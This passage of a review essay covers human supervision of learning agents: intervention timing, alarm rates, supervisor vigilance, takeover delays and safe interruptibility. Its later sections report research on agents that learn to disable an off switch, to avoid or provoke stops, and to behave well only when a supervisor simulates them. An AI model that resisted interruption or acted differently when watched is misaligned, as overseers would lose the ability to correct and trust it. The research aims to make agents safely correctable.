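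On five physical tasks, the trained robots succeeded 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a human operator provides the corrections. People controlled the robot in 0.77 percent of training steps, against 54 percent under HIL-SERL, but the robot still received help in 56 percent of steps, nearly all of it automated. When the researchers replaced the learned scheduler with one that chose at random with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88 to 75 percent on one task and from 85 to 80 percent on another. Good automated help mattered more than its timing on these tasks, since success fell to zero on both without the planned movements.

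The scheduler also doesn't decide when a person is needed for safety. It maximizes task reward, and Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a separate override. People used the override mainly early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states, so someone still had to notice those states. The 0.77 percent figure measures how rarely people had to take control, not how long they could safely look away.

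### When danger is rare

Suppose a car takes a million steps and 100 of them are risky. A detector that catches 99 percent of risky steps and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe ones will catch 99 risky steps and give $0.01 \times 999{,}900$, or about 10,000, false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and at ten steps a second the supervisor gets an alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the risky steps.

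Requiring two alarms in a row, as AutoIntervene does, would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 risky steps if the detector's errors at successive steps were independent. But successive states look much alike, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next.

Most experiments hardly test whether a machine asks for help unnecessarily, because their robots fail often. The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger still failed to place the ring in 27 of 100 trials, so a call for help was often justified. AutoIntervene measured false alarms in ten ordinary runs of a box-opening task. Its program never interrupted a run unnecessarily, while two older methods interrupted eight or nine of the ten. With only ten runs, however, the program's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent.

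False alarms matter less when a program provides the help. An automated controller can assist a fleet of robots in 56 percent of their steps, which no human supervisor could do, as long as its help is safe and the robots still get enough practice on their own.

### What asking for help can guarantee

None of these systems can guarantee that it will call before every disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out conditions under which a guarantee is possible. In their model, the agent receives an input $x_t$ at each step, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor's action $\pi^m(x_t)$ is carried out and the agent learns what it was. Let $\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$ be the probability of getting through step $t$ without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability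 of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these values, and the agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

This is a demanding standard. Suppose an agent acts for 10,000 steps and takes a 5 percent risk of catastrophe in each of 100 of them. Its average risk is only 0.05 percent per step, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent. Such an agent can still score well under theories of learning based only on average performance.

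Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent needs no examples of catastrophe and never observes the probabilities $\mu_t$. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The mentor has a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks. The mentor can make mistakes, but the agent is then only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.
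- An answer for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs. Formally, using the mentor's action from $x'$ at $x$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes can be undone.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without the last assumption, any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps has a worst case in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. Without the assumption about similar inputs, the algorithm can't reliably apply the mentor's answer in one situation to the next, however alike they look.

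Even a simple rule can be too hard to learn if the inputs are chosen badly. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the distance to the next car is below some fixed number. The agent knows that the mentor brakes at 10 meters and not at 30. The next case is 20 meters. Whatever the mentor does there, the following case can fall in the middle of the remaining gap, and so on forever. For such rules, the guarantee also requires that inputs come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small range.

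The guarantee describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit, so an engineer can't use it alone to determine how safe a particular car will be next week. In the model, the mentor's action also depends only on the agent's input, which excludes a driver who slows down for ice that the car's sensors can't detect.

Earlier work, including Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), combines asking for help with Bayesian inference. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of its environment and updates these probabilities as it observes more. According to Plaut and colleagues, Bayesian methods require that the initial set of models include the true one or a good approximation, and that the agent can compute or approximate the updated probabilities. A short list of possible environments can meet both conditions but is unrealistic for many tasks. If the true environment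 is missing from the list, the agent could become confident in a wrong model and stop asking for help while it still needs it.

### Learning about failures that supervision prevents

A program needs examples of failure to learn to estimate risk, but the supervisor's job is to prevent failures. If no recorded run contains a violation, $c_t$ is always 0, and an estimate of zero risk everywhere satisfies the recursive equation. A program trained on data from good supervision can therefore learn that nothing is dangerous.

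Thananjeyan and colleagues handled this by causing violations on purpose before the main training began. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, they added random movements when the gripper came close. A thousand recorded steps were enough for this task, but performance was much worse without this preparation. The method is acceptable with plastic obstacles but can't be used where a collision could injure people, such as pedestrians.

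Neither AutoIntervene nor AIM measures danger directly. AutoIntervene uses only successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure, but it can't distinguish a harmless new situation from a dangerous one. AIM learns from the expert's disagreements with the agent, so it also misses whatever dangers the expert overlooked.

Recovery RL's risk estimate also includes the effect of the recovery policy, because it learns from runs in which that policy could step in. If a person reliably catches the drifting car at step 18, an estimate trained the same way would show little risk at step 12. That is correct while the person is there, but a program that used the estimate to decide whether the person could leave would underestimate the risk of leaving.

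Even if a detector can be trained without failures, testing it requires them. It would have to catch about 300 independent failures without a miss before testers could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of all failures. If the 100 risky steps in a million belong to ten separate incidents, collecting 300 incidents would take 30 million steps, or about five weeks of continuous driving. AutoIntervene caught every failure in ten runs in which the researchers had moved a box by 5 centimeters, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 74 percent. Researchers could safely move a box 300 times, though it would be tedious. For a car among pedestrians, most of the failures would have to come from a simulator, and the test's reliability would depend on how realistically the simulated people behave.

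## How reliable are the people who intervene?

The methods described so far depend on several abilities of the supervisor:

- **Attention:** HG-DAgger, EIL and Predictive Preference Learning need someone who watches the whole time. EIL also counts a lapse of attention as approval.
- **Foresight:** An early takeover needs someone who can see trouble coming.
- **Speed:** The person has to act while a correction can still help.
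- **Good corrections:** Methods that copy the person's actions assume those actions are worth copying.
- **Consistency:** A rule that treats all takeovers alike assumes the person would react the same way to the same state an hour later.

### Attention during long sessions

Psychologists use the word vigilance for the ability to keep watching for rare events. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Mackworth's 1948 laboratory experiments, in which people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. Detection on a simulated radar display fell markedly within the first half hour, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Another review, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reports that work with little physical activity and a constant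 demand for attention reliably produces this decline. Watching a learning agent also involves little physical activity and demands constant attention.

Some of the best results come from sessions too short to show such a decline. Training with Predictive Preference Learning took 12 minutes, and the delivery robot and the four-legged robot each needed about seven minutes of supervision. For each task, Ai and colleagues collected 100 corrected runs, which took more than two hours of watching. A supervisor who takes the controls every minute or so may stay more alert than someone at a radar screen, and a drifting car is visible for longer than a brief signal. The laboratory results therefore suggest a problem but don't show how large it would be.

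Researchers have proposed two explanations for missed signals, with different consequences for learning. The person may become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or may start to require stronger evidence before responding. Suppose a fresh supervisor steps in at 84 percent of bad moments and 16 percent of harmless ones. In the standard model of signal detection, a supervisor who only becomes more reluctant might step in at 50 percent of bad moments and 2 percent of harmless ones, while one whose perception gets worse might step in at 69 and 31 percent. The reluctant supervisor's takeovers are stronger evidence of a mistake than the fresh supervisor's, but the absence of a takeover is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. When perception gets worse, both kinds of evidence become weaker. To tell these cases apart, someone must judge the moments when the supervisor didn't act as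 well as the recorded takeovers.

### Trust in a machine that rarely fails

Successful training makes the supervisor's job harder. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people can become complacent when they go from operating a machine to supervising one that very rarely fails. They also lose some of their ability to predict what the machine will do. When it does fail, they may struggle to understand why and to choose the right response. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

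A human-gated supervisor gradually moves into this position as the agent improves, while a robot-gated supervisor starts there. A robot arm can often stop and wait while the person works out what has gone wrong, but a car at full speed cannot.

### What makes people step in

The most direct measurements of people's timing come from the eight participants in *Q-OIL*. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it trained on three tasks, for a total of about 200,000 recorded steps across all participants. They watched two camera views and steered with a 3D mouse.

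To analyze the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with value functions that estimated how close the robot was to success. The robot's actions scored about the same at takeovers as at other times, but the estimated value had usually leveled off or fallen over the preceding steps. People therefore seemed to respond to a lack of progress over time rather than to single bad actions. The simulated supervisors that Luo and colleagues used for RLIF instead compared the robot's present action with their own.

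The researchers had told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains this finding. The tasks also involved no real danger. A car drifting toward a barrier makes good progress until it hits, so the study provides little evidence about how early people would step in to prevent an accident.

The researchers turned the pattern into a rule under which a takeover is likely when the value has changed by less than a threshold over the last $k$ steps. The fitted threshold was −0.158 over nine steps, so the rule responds to a clear decline more than to a standstill. On held-out test data, it identified 61 percent of the moments when people intervened. Only 17.5 percent of the interventions it predicted happened, compared with 8.4 percent for random guesses made at the human intervention rate. Progress therefore helps predict when people intervene,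 but most of the timing remains unexplained.

### Are the corrections any good?

The researchers also compared each human action with the action the robot would have taken in the same state. The human action scored higher on the reference value function in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, where chance would give 50 percent. This function scores each action as if the reference policy took over afterwards, so it can undervalue an action that begins a different but workable plan. The comparison is also between single steps, although a correction may only make sense as a whole movement.

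A second measure covers whole takeovers. For one that starts at step $t$ and lasts $k$ steps, the score is

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}$$

where $V^*$ is the reference value and $\gamma$ the discount. The only reward in these tasks came at success, so $V^*$ is roughly $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps still needed. The formula therefore gives the number of steps saved per step of human control. A 20-step takeover that leaves the robot 10 steps closer to its goal scores 0.5, and perfect control scores 1.

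By this measure, 83 percent of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1 percent lost progress. Some operators may have sensibly backed away where the reference policy had a quicker way out. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a correction shows the best available action. People's actions also scored worse during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations, perhaps because a takeover starts from an awkward position they did not choose.

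People also chose different strategies from the ones the robots eventually learned. A robot might learn to grasp an object from the left while its supervisor kept correcting it toward the right, even though both grasps work. An agent that copies such corrections has to reconcile two incompatible movements.

### Corrections as suggestions

*Q-OIL* is also the name of the researchers' learning method, which treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It uses reinforcement learning with two value functions. The task value $Q_{\text{task}}$ learns only from the task's reward $r$, while the optimistic value $Q_{\text{opt}}$ adds a small bonus $b$ whenever the person is in control. Their training targets are

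$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \qquad\qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value. It also clones the person's actions, with a low weight.

In most of the experiments, $b$ was 0.025. Suppose the robot's own grasp has a task value of 0.60 and the person's has 0.59. The bonus raises the person's to 0.615, so the robot favors it. If the person's grasp has a task value of only 0.50, the robot keeps its own. Early in training, when the robot has never succeeded and all its estimates are near zero, even this small bonus can steer it toward the places the person went.

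With a single value function, the bonus for the human action would also raise the value of the mistake that made the person step in. The agent could then learn to repeat that mistake. The same incentive caused the simple reward scheme described by Peng and colleagues to fail. In *Q-OIL*, both targets use the task value of the next state, so the bonus raises only the value of the human action. In simulation, a version with one value function performed worse as the bonus grew, while the full method worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

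Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. *Q-OIL* reached the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions, while RLIF learned almost nothing within the available training. A two-armed robot also learned two physical tasks with and without the bonus, with the method otherwise unchanged. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans in 7 of 10 trials with the bonus and 3 of 10 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both tasks, people controlled the robot for a smaller share of training when it used the bonus. Another training run, with different corrections, might have given a different result.

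### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of how quickly people intervene come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The mean was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the research literature and 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers.

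The distribution of takeover times has a long tail, so some drivers need far more time than the mean. These slow drivers matter most for safety, but an average doesn't show how slow they are. The 520 cases are themselves averages from different studies and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The top value is an outlier, as *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found no other value above 8.7 seconds in a nearly identical collection.

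People who react faster don't necessarily intervene more safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice to take over but most safely with seven. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

The learned risk estimate from the previous section, with a discount of 0.95, triggered an alarm at step 15, 1.3 seconds before the drifting car hit the barrier. A driver who needed 2.72 seconds to respond would first touch the wheel 1.4 seconds after the crash. Some real cars give even less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two vehicles requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lanes.

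### Does a preview give people enough time?

Operators can get less warning than a preview's length suggests. Predictive Preference Learning replaces its one-second forecast once a second, so a crash can first appear anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds ahead. In PHIL, Jiang and colleagues update the 1.5-second preview every half second, so a bad movement should appear at least a second in advance. But the policy makes a new plan at each update, so the operator may have almost no warning if the bad movement is only in the newest plan.

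| Event | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Warning from a Predictive Preference Learning forecast | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Warning from a PHIL preview, if successive plans agree | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Mean takeover time in manufacturers' data | 1.14 |
| Mean takeover time in the research literature | 2.72 |
| Notice that gave the safest reactions in one driving experiment | 7 |

The comparison is unfair to the previews, because many of the drivers were reading or watching videos when the request came, whereas the supervisors of these agents were already watching with a controller in hand. The supervisors could also see a problem develop over several forecasts, as the dots moved closer to the barrier, but they had no alarm to tell them when to act. Because the warning times are so short, previews should mainly help people who are already paying close attention.

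A longer preview would give people more time but would be less accurate. The forecast assumes that the agent repeats one action, which can cause needless takeovers even over one second and would be clearly unrealistic over seven.

A forecast can also create false confidence. The version that treats other traffic as stationary would show a safe green path even if another car were about to pull out, and a supervisor who has learned to rely on the color might look less carefully at the road. PHIL shows the policy's actual plan, so it predicts the gripper's path more accurately, but it doesn't show whether the gripper will hold the lemon. Cai and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both claim that previews reduce mental effort, but neither group measured it. To test directly for false confidence, researchers could show people some deliberately wrong forecasts and count the needless takeovers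 and missed dangers.

### Programs in place of people

Many experiments use trained programs as supervisors because people are slow, expensive and variable. Cai and colleagues used both programs and people in the driving task, so the two can be compared. Every agent in the table trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Success with people (percent) | Success with a trained network (percent) | Steps controlled by people | Steps controlled by the network |
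|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76 | 81 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46 | 56 | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45 | 49 | 3,200 | 2,900 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 23 | 33 | 5,200 | 2,700 |
| HACO | 11 | 36 | 6,300 | 2,600 |
| EIL | 1 | 11 | 6,900 | 3,900 |

All six methods did better and used fewer corrections when the network intervened than when people did, although the people were better drivers, with 95 percent success compared with the network's 83. The network applied the same takeover rule every time and never got tired or distracted, which may have made it easier to learn from. A network may also be easier for another network to imitate than a person is. The methods ranked the same in both cases, except that HACO and Intervention Weighted Regression traded places. On this evidence, testing with programs instead of people is a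 reasonable way to choose between methods, but it overestimates the success rate and underestimates the human effort.

The ranking of methods also depends on which program simulates the supervisor. In *Q-OIL*, a simulated supervisor that stepped in after a loss of progress produced the same ranking of six methods as the four human participants. Supervisors that acted at random or reacted to single bad actions produced different rankings, and reacting to single bad actions favored HG-DAgger. The researchers had fitted the progress rule to human data from similar tasks, so its match with the human ranking may not carry over to driving.

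Several conclusions in earlier sections rest entirely on experiments in which programs took the place of human supervisors. These include AIM's ability to call an expert at the right time and RLIF's success with very weak supervisors. People supervised Predictive Preference Learning only in the main driving experiment. People made all the corrections for PHIL on a physical robot, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many operators took part.

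### How people interrupt software agents

People now supervise software agents in everyday work. Data from that work show how supervisors behave outside a laboratory, but not what an agent would learn from their interruptions.

Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40 percent among users with 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and interrupting, which would resemble human-gated supervision. But the rise in automatic approval may not reflect growing trust. Anthropic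 notes, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default, so some users may just be changing a setting to suit their preferences.

Step-by-step approval may not involve much checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that review can become a habit. The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users check. If 3 percent of commands are bad, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 3 percent at random would both approve 97 percent, though the random reviewer would approve nearly all the bad ones. Anthropic says its automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, but the company was also promoting that mode.

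People interrupt for many reasons, and some have little to do with a mistake by the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users stepped in when an agent was stuck or had ignored a price limit, but also when it couldn't handle a menu or a test meant to block automated visitors. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly after earlier errors had forced them to repeat a task. A rule like EIL's would count all of these interruptions against the agent.

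The mistake may also be the person's rather than the agent's. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web agents respond when a user adds to a request, corrects an error in it or withdraws part of it. This benchmark also uses a program in place of people, since a language model wrote the interruptions.

Even a justified interruption may contain little instruction. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, a user asked an agent to update a project's README, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The agent could tell from the timing that it had gone wrong, but the correction gave it no new instructions.

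## Does being overruled change what the agent learns?

An agent may learn from being stopped even if the person didn't intend to teach it anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and takes it indoors, so it gets no reward.

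If the robot averages the rewards it received, outdoor work is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, and it learns to stay inside and sort. If it values carrying by the reward it brings when nobody interferes, outdoor work is worth 1, and it keeps going out. The designers want the second result. They chose the right rewards, and the person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the stops have in effect changed the task.

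Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data doesn't reliably solve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to add its own bias. For example, if people mostly stop runs that are going badly, the remaining runs overstate how well the work goes.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, as if the robot had chosen to shut down, instead of as something that happens to it. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that the robot follows when interrupted, and $\theta_t$ the probability that a call at time $t$ takes effect. The robot then acts according to

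$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy. They call $\pi$ safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 lets $\pi$ become as good as the best possible policy in the long run. The comparison covers the situations that the interrupted robot actually reaches, and it assumes that no more interruptions will follow. The robot should therefore learn to do what would be best if nobody ever stopped it again, which gives it no reason to avoid stops or to seek them.

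Whether a robot learns this way can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard forms of temporal-difference learning that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$. They differ in the target for the value of the last action:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that the robot actually carries out in the next state $s'$, including a forced one.

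If each warehouse job is a separate run and there is no discounting, carrying has a value of 1 once the robot is outside, and shutting down has a value of 0. Q-learning assigns going outside the larger value, 1. Sarsa uses the value of whichever action followed, so its estimate for going outside averages 0.5, and the robot stays in to sort. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which samples the next action from the robot's own policy even when the robot was forced to do something else.

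Their proof for Q-learning requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and limits on the rewards and the size of the updates. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its random exploration gradually fades, which is why $\theta_t$ can't be 1 from the start. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also explains that agents that people interrupt constantly may never find the best policy.

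In one schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions, a stop takes effect with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. On the hundredth visit, a stop still has a one in ten chance of failing. That may be acceptable when the risk is a robot getting wet, but not when a car is about to hit a barrier. A supervisor who blocks every crash violates the proof's conditions, and the agent may never learn the value of the blocked action.

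The definition also assumes that the designers chose the right reward. If the reward favors a dangerous shortcut, a safely interruptible agent learns to take it. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealized agent that no computer could run. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can easily have it too.

### Learning rules that ignore an override

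Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied every case in which the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose, including supervisor overrides and damaged motors. They added to the usual model of reinforcement learning a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They worked out how four learning rules respond to this function.

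Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, ignore being overruled and learn the policy that would be best if no actions were modified. Standard Sarsa, also called Empirical Sarsa, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, so it can learn to avoid places where a supervisor will overrule it. Evolution strategies, which try many versions of a policy and favor those that earn the most reward, adapt to modifications in any way that raises the total reward.

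They tested the rules on two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first steps on a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
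| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa being on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It is on-policy in the sense that it estimates the value of the agent's current policy, yet it ignores overrides because, unlike standard Sarsa, it leaves forced actions out of its estimate of future reward.

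None of the four rules behaved well in both worlds, since a rule that ignores the supervisor also ignores the effects of the whisky. A designer can get the right behavior in each world by choosing which action the program records. Q-learning ignores the modification if the program records the action that took place, but takes it into account if the program records the action the agent chose, because the modification then looks like part of the world.

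Q-learning therefore doesn't guarantee safe interruptibility by itself. If the warehouse program recorded "carry" every time the robot tried to carry a box, including when a person shut it down, Q-learning would also value carrying at 0.5. *Trial without Error* likewise notes that frequent blocking in effect changed the rules of the game for the agents.

In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act on a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in the simulation, so the supervisor aborted the task and they received a reward of −3. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task, earning 3. A policy that never exploited the flaw would have earned 2.

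Langlois and Everitt write that the agents with the lowest reward were arguably the best, because their behavior made the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Each rule gave the same result in all 100 training runs, but the environment has only three states. The experiment shows the behavior that the rules tend to produce after long training, which a large neural network may not reach.

### Penalizing the stop

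Ignoring overrides is less helpful when the agent is making a mistake. Suppose a supervisor straightens the drifting car at step 18 every time, and the learning rule ignores the correction. The car never hits the barrier, so nothing in its reward shows that drifting is worse than driving straight. It may propose the same drift on every run, in which case it will always need the supervisor.

A penalty for being stopped, such as RLIF's reward of −1, gives the agent a reason to change. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by preventing the stop without correcting the error. The penalty also does harm when the stop has nothing to do with an error. If the warehouse robot receives a reward of −1 for each stop in the rain, outdoor work has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$, and the robot has even less reason to go out than before.

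Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested this in Lunar Lander, a game where the agent must land a spacecraft. A simulated supervisor stopped the run whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to do so by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

The penalty can't tell the agent which of the policies that avoid all stops to choose, because they all score zero. Pronovost and colleagues proved that no fixed way of choosing among them is right for every possible task. Their method, RIFT, uses the agent's starting policy $\pi_0$ as a guide and maximizes

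$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one, and $\omega$ sets how much that matters. If the starting policy comes from demonstrations of landing, hovering forever is a large departure from it.

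With RIFT, the agent learned to land. In another Lunar Lander test, the supervisor stopped any action that was clearly worse than an expert's. RIFT succeeded in 99 percent of runs and the penalty alone in 62 percent. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT's success rate stayed at 99 percent, while the penalty alone fell to 1 percent.

RIFT depends on a starting policy that contains useful information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tried a starting policy that had learned only from stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. All their supervisors were programs, so the results don't show how well RIFT would work with human supervisors.

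Setting the penalty to zero doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid stops. In many training programs, a stop ends the run, and the agent loses all the reward it would have received afterward. If the rest of the run has a value of 10 and the discount is 0.99, a stop with no penalty still lowers the agent's return by 9.9. If the rest of the run has a negative value, the agent benefits from being stopped and may learn to cause stops. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes both possibilities.

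Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated the first of these. They set the penalty to zero but treated each stop as the end of the task. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They solved this by ending the run but calculating its value as if it had continued. The learning target becomes $-e + \gamma V(s')$ instead of $-e$, where $e = 1$ for a stop and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state.

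*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, limits the total penalty instead. It penalizes the steps before a takeover, most heavily the last one, but only for the first $K$ takeovers in a run. This keeps the penalties from outweighing the reward for finishing the task, but errors that lead to later takeovers in the same run carry no intervention penalty.

Methods that train directly on the person's action avoid part of this dilemma. The training losses of HG-DAgger and Predictive Preference Learning don't count future takeovers, so they give the agent no direct incentive to avoid being overruled. But both methods need the person to show what the agent should do instead, and just stopping the agent doesn't show that.

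### Overrides and the agent's memory

Training can also ignore actions that the policy proposed but didn't carry out. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a simulated drone to avoid other aircraft. While a supervisor controlled the drone, its policy kept proposing actions, but the training rule neither reinforced nor discouraged them.

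Overrides can still affect the policy. The program estimates future rewards from what happened under the supervisor's control, and those estimates affect how it values the actions before the override. In these experiments, overrides came at random times during training, so the drone couldn't prevent them. If the supervisor reacted to the drone's behavior, the drone could learn under the same rule to avoid situations that lead to overrides.

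The main finding concerns what happens within a single flight after training. The drone's network has a memory that summarizes its recent observations and actions, which it needs because the drone often can't see its destination or the nearby traffic. During an override, the memory keeps updating while the drone follows a path its own policy didn't choose.

Conrad and colleagues flew each scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In 15 percent of the pairs, the drone collided after regaining control but not in the undisturbed flight. This excludes collisions during the override or in the first 15 steps after it. A single long override did more harm than several short ones. With one override of 20 steps (two seconds), the drone failed its mission in the overridden flight but completed it in the undisturbed one in 48 percent of all pairs. With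 four overrides of five steps each, it did so in about 30 percent.

The harm came partly from the drone being in a different place and partly from its memory. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, the collision rate rose by 4.6 percent even though the drone's position hadn't changed. Erasing the memory after an override made collisions more frequent, because the drone also lost information it needed.

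The network did better when it was told that a supervisor had replaced its last action and what action it had originally proposed. Three designs based on this idea cut the collision rate after an override from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, the share of flight pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed fell from about 65 percent to between 21 and 25 percent. The main experiments used simplified two-dimensional flight, and the researchers say that more training runs would make the results more reliable.

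These failures also make it harder for an agent to learn from takeovers. Suppose a drone flies badly after an override and the supervisor steps in again. A learning rule that attributes takeovers to the agent's preceding actions would count the second takeover as evidence of a bad policy, even though the first takeover helped cause the problem.

### Fewer interventions or fewer errors?

It is tempting to judge progress by how often the supervisor steps in, but this number also depends on what the supervisor notices. If the agent makes errors of type $k$ at rate $e_k$, the supervisor catches a share $c_k$ of them, and unnecessary interventions happen at rate $f$, then

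$$\text{intervention rate} = \sum_k c_k e_k + f$$

Suppose a car makes two kinds of error. It drifts over the lane line, which the supervisor catches 95 percent of the time, and it follows other cars too closely, which the supervisor never notices. The supervisor makes no unnecessary interventions. Training on the takeovers nearly eliminates the drift.

| Per 100 drives | Before training | After training |
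|---|---|---|
| Drifts over the line | 40 | 2 |
| Following too closely | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | 50 | 12 |
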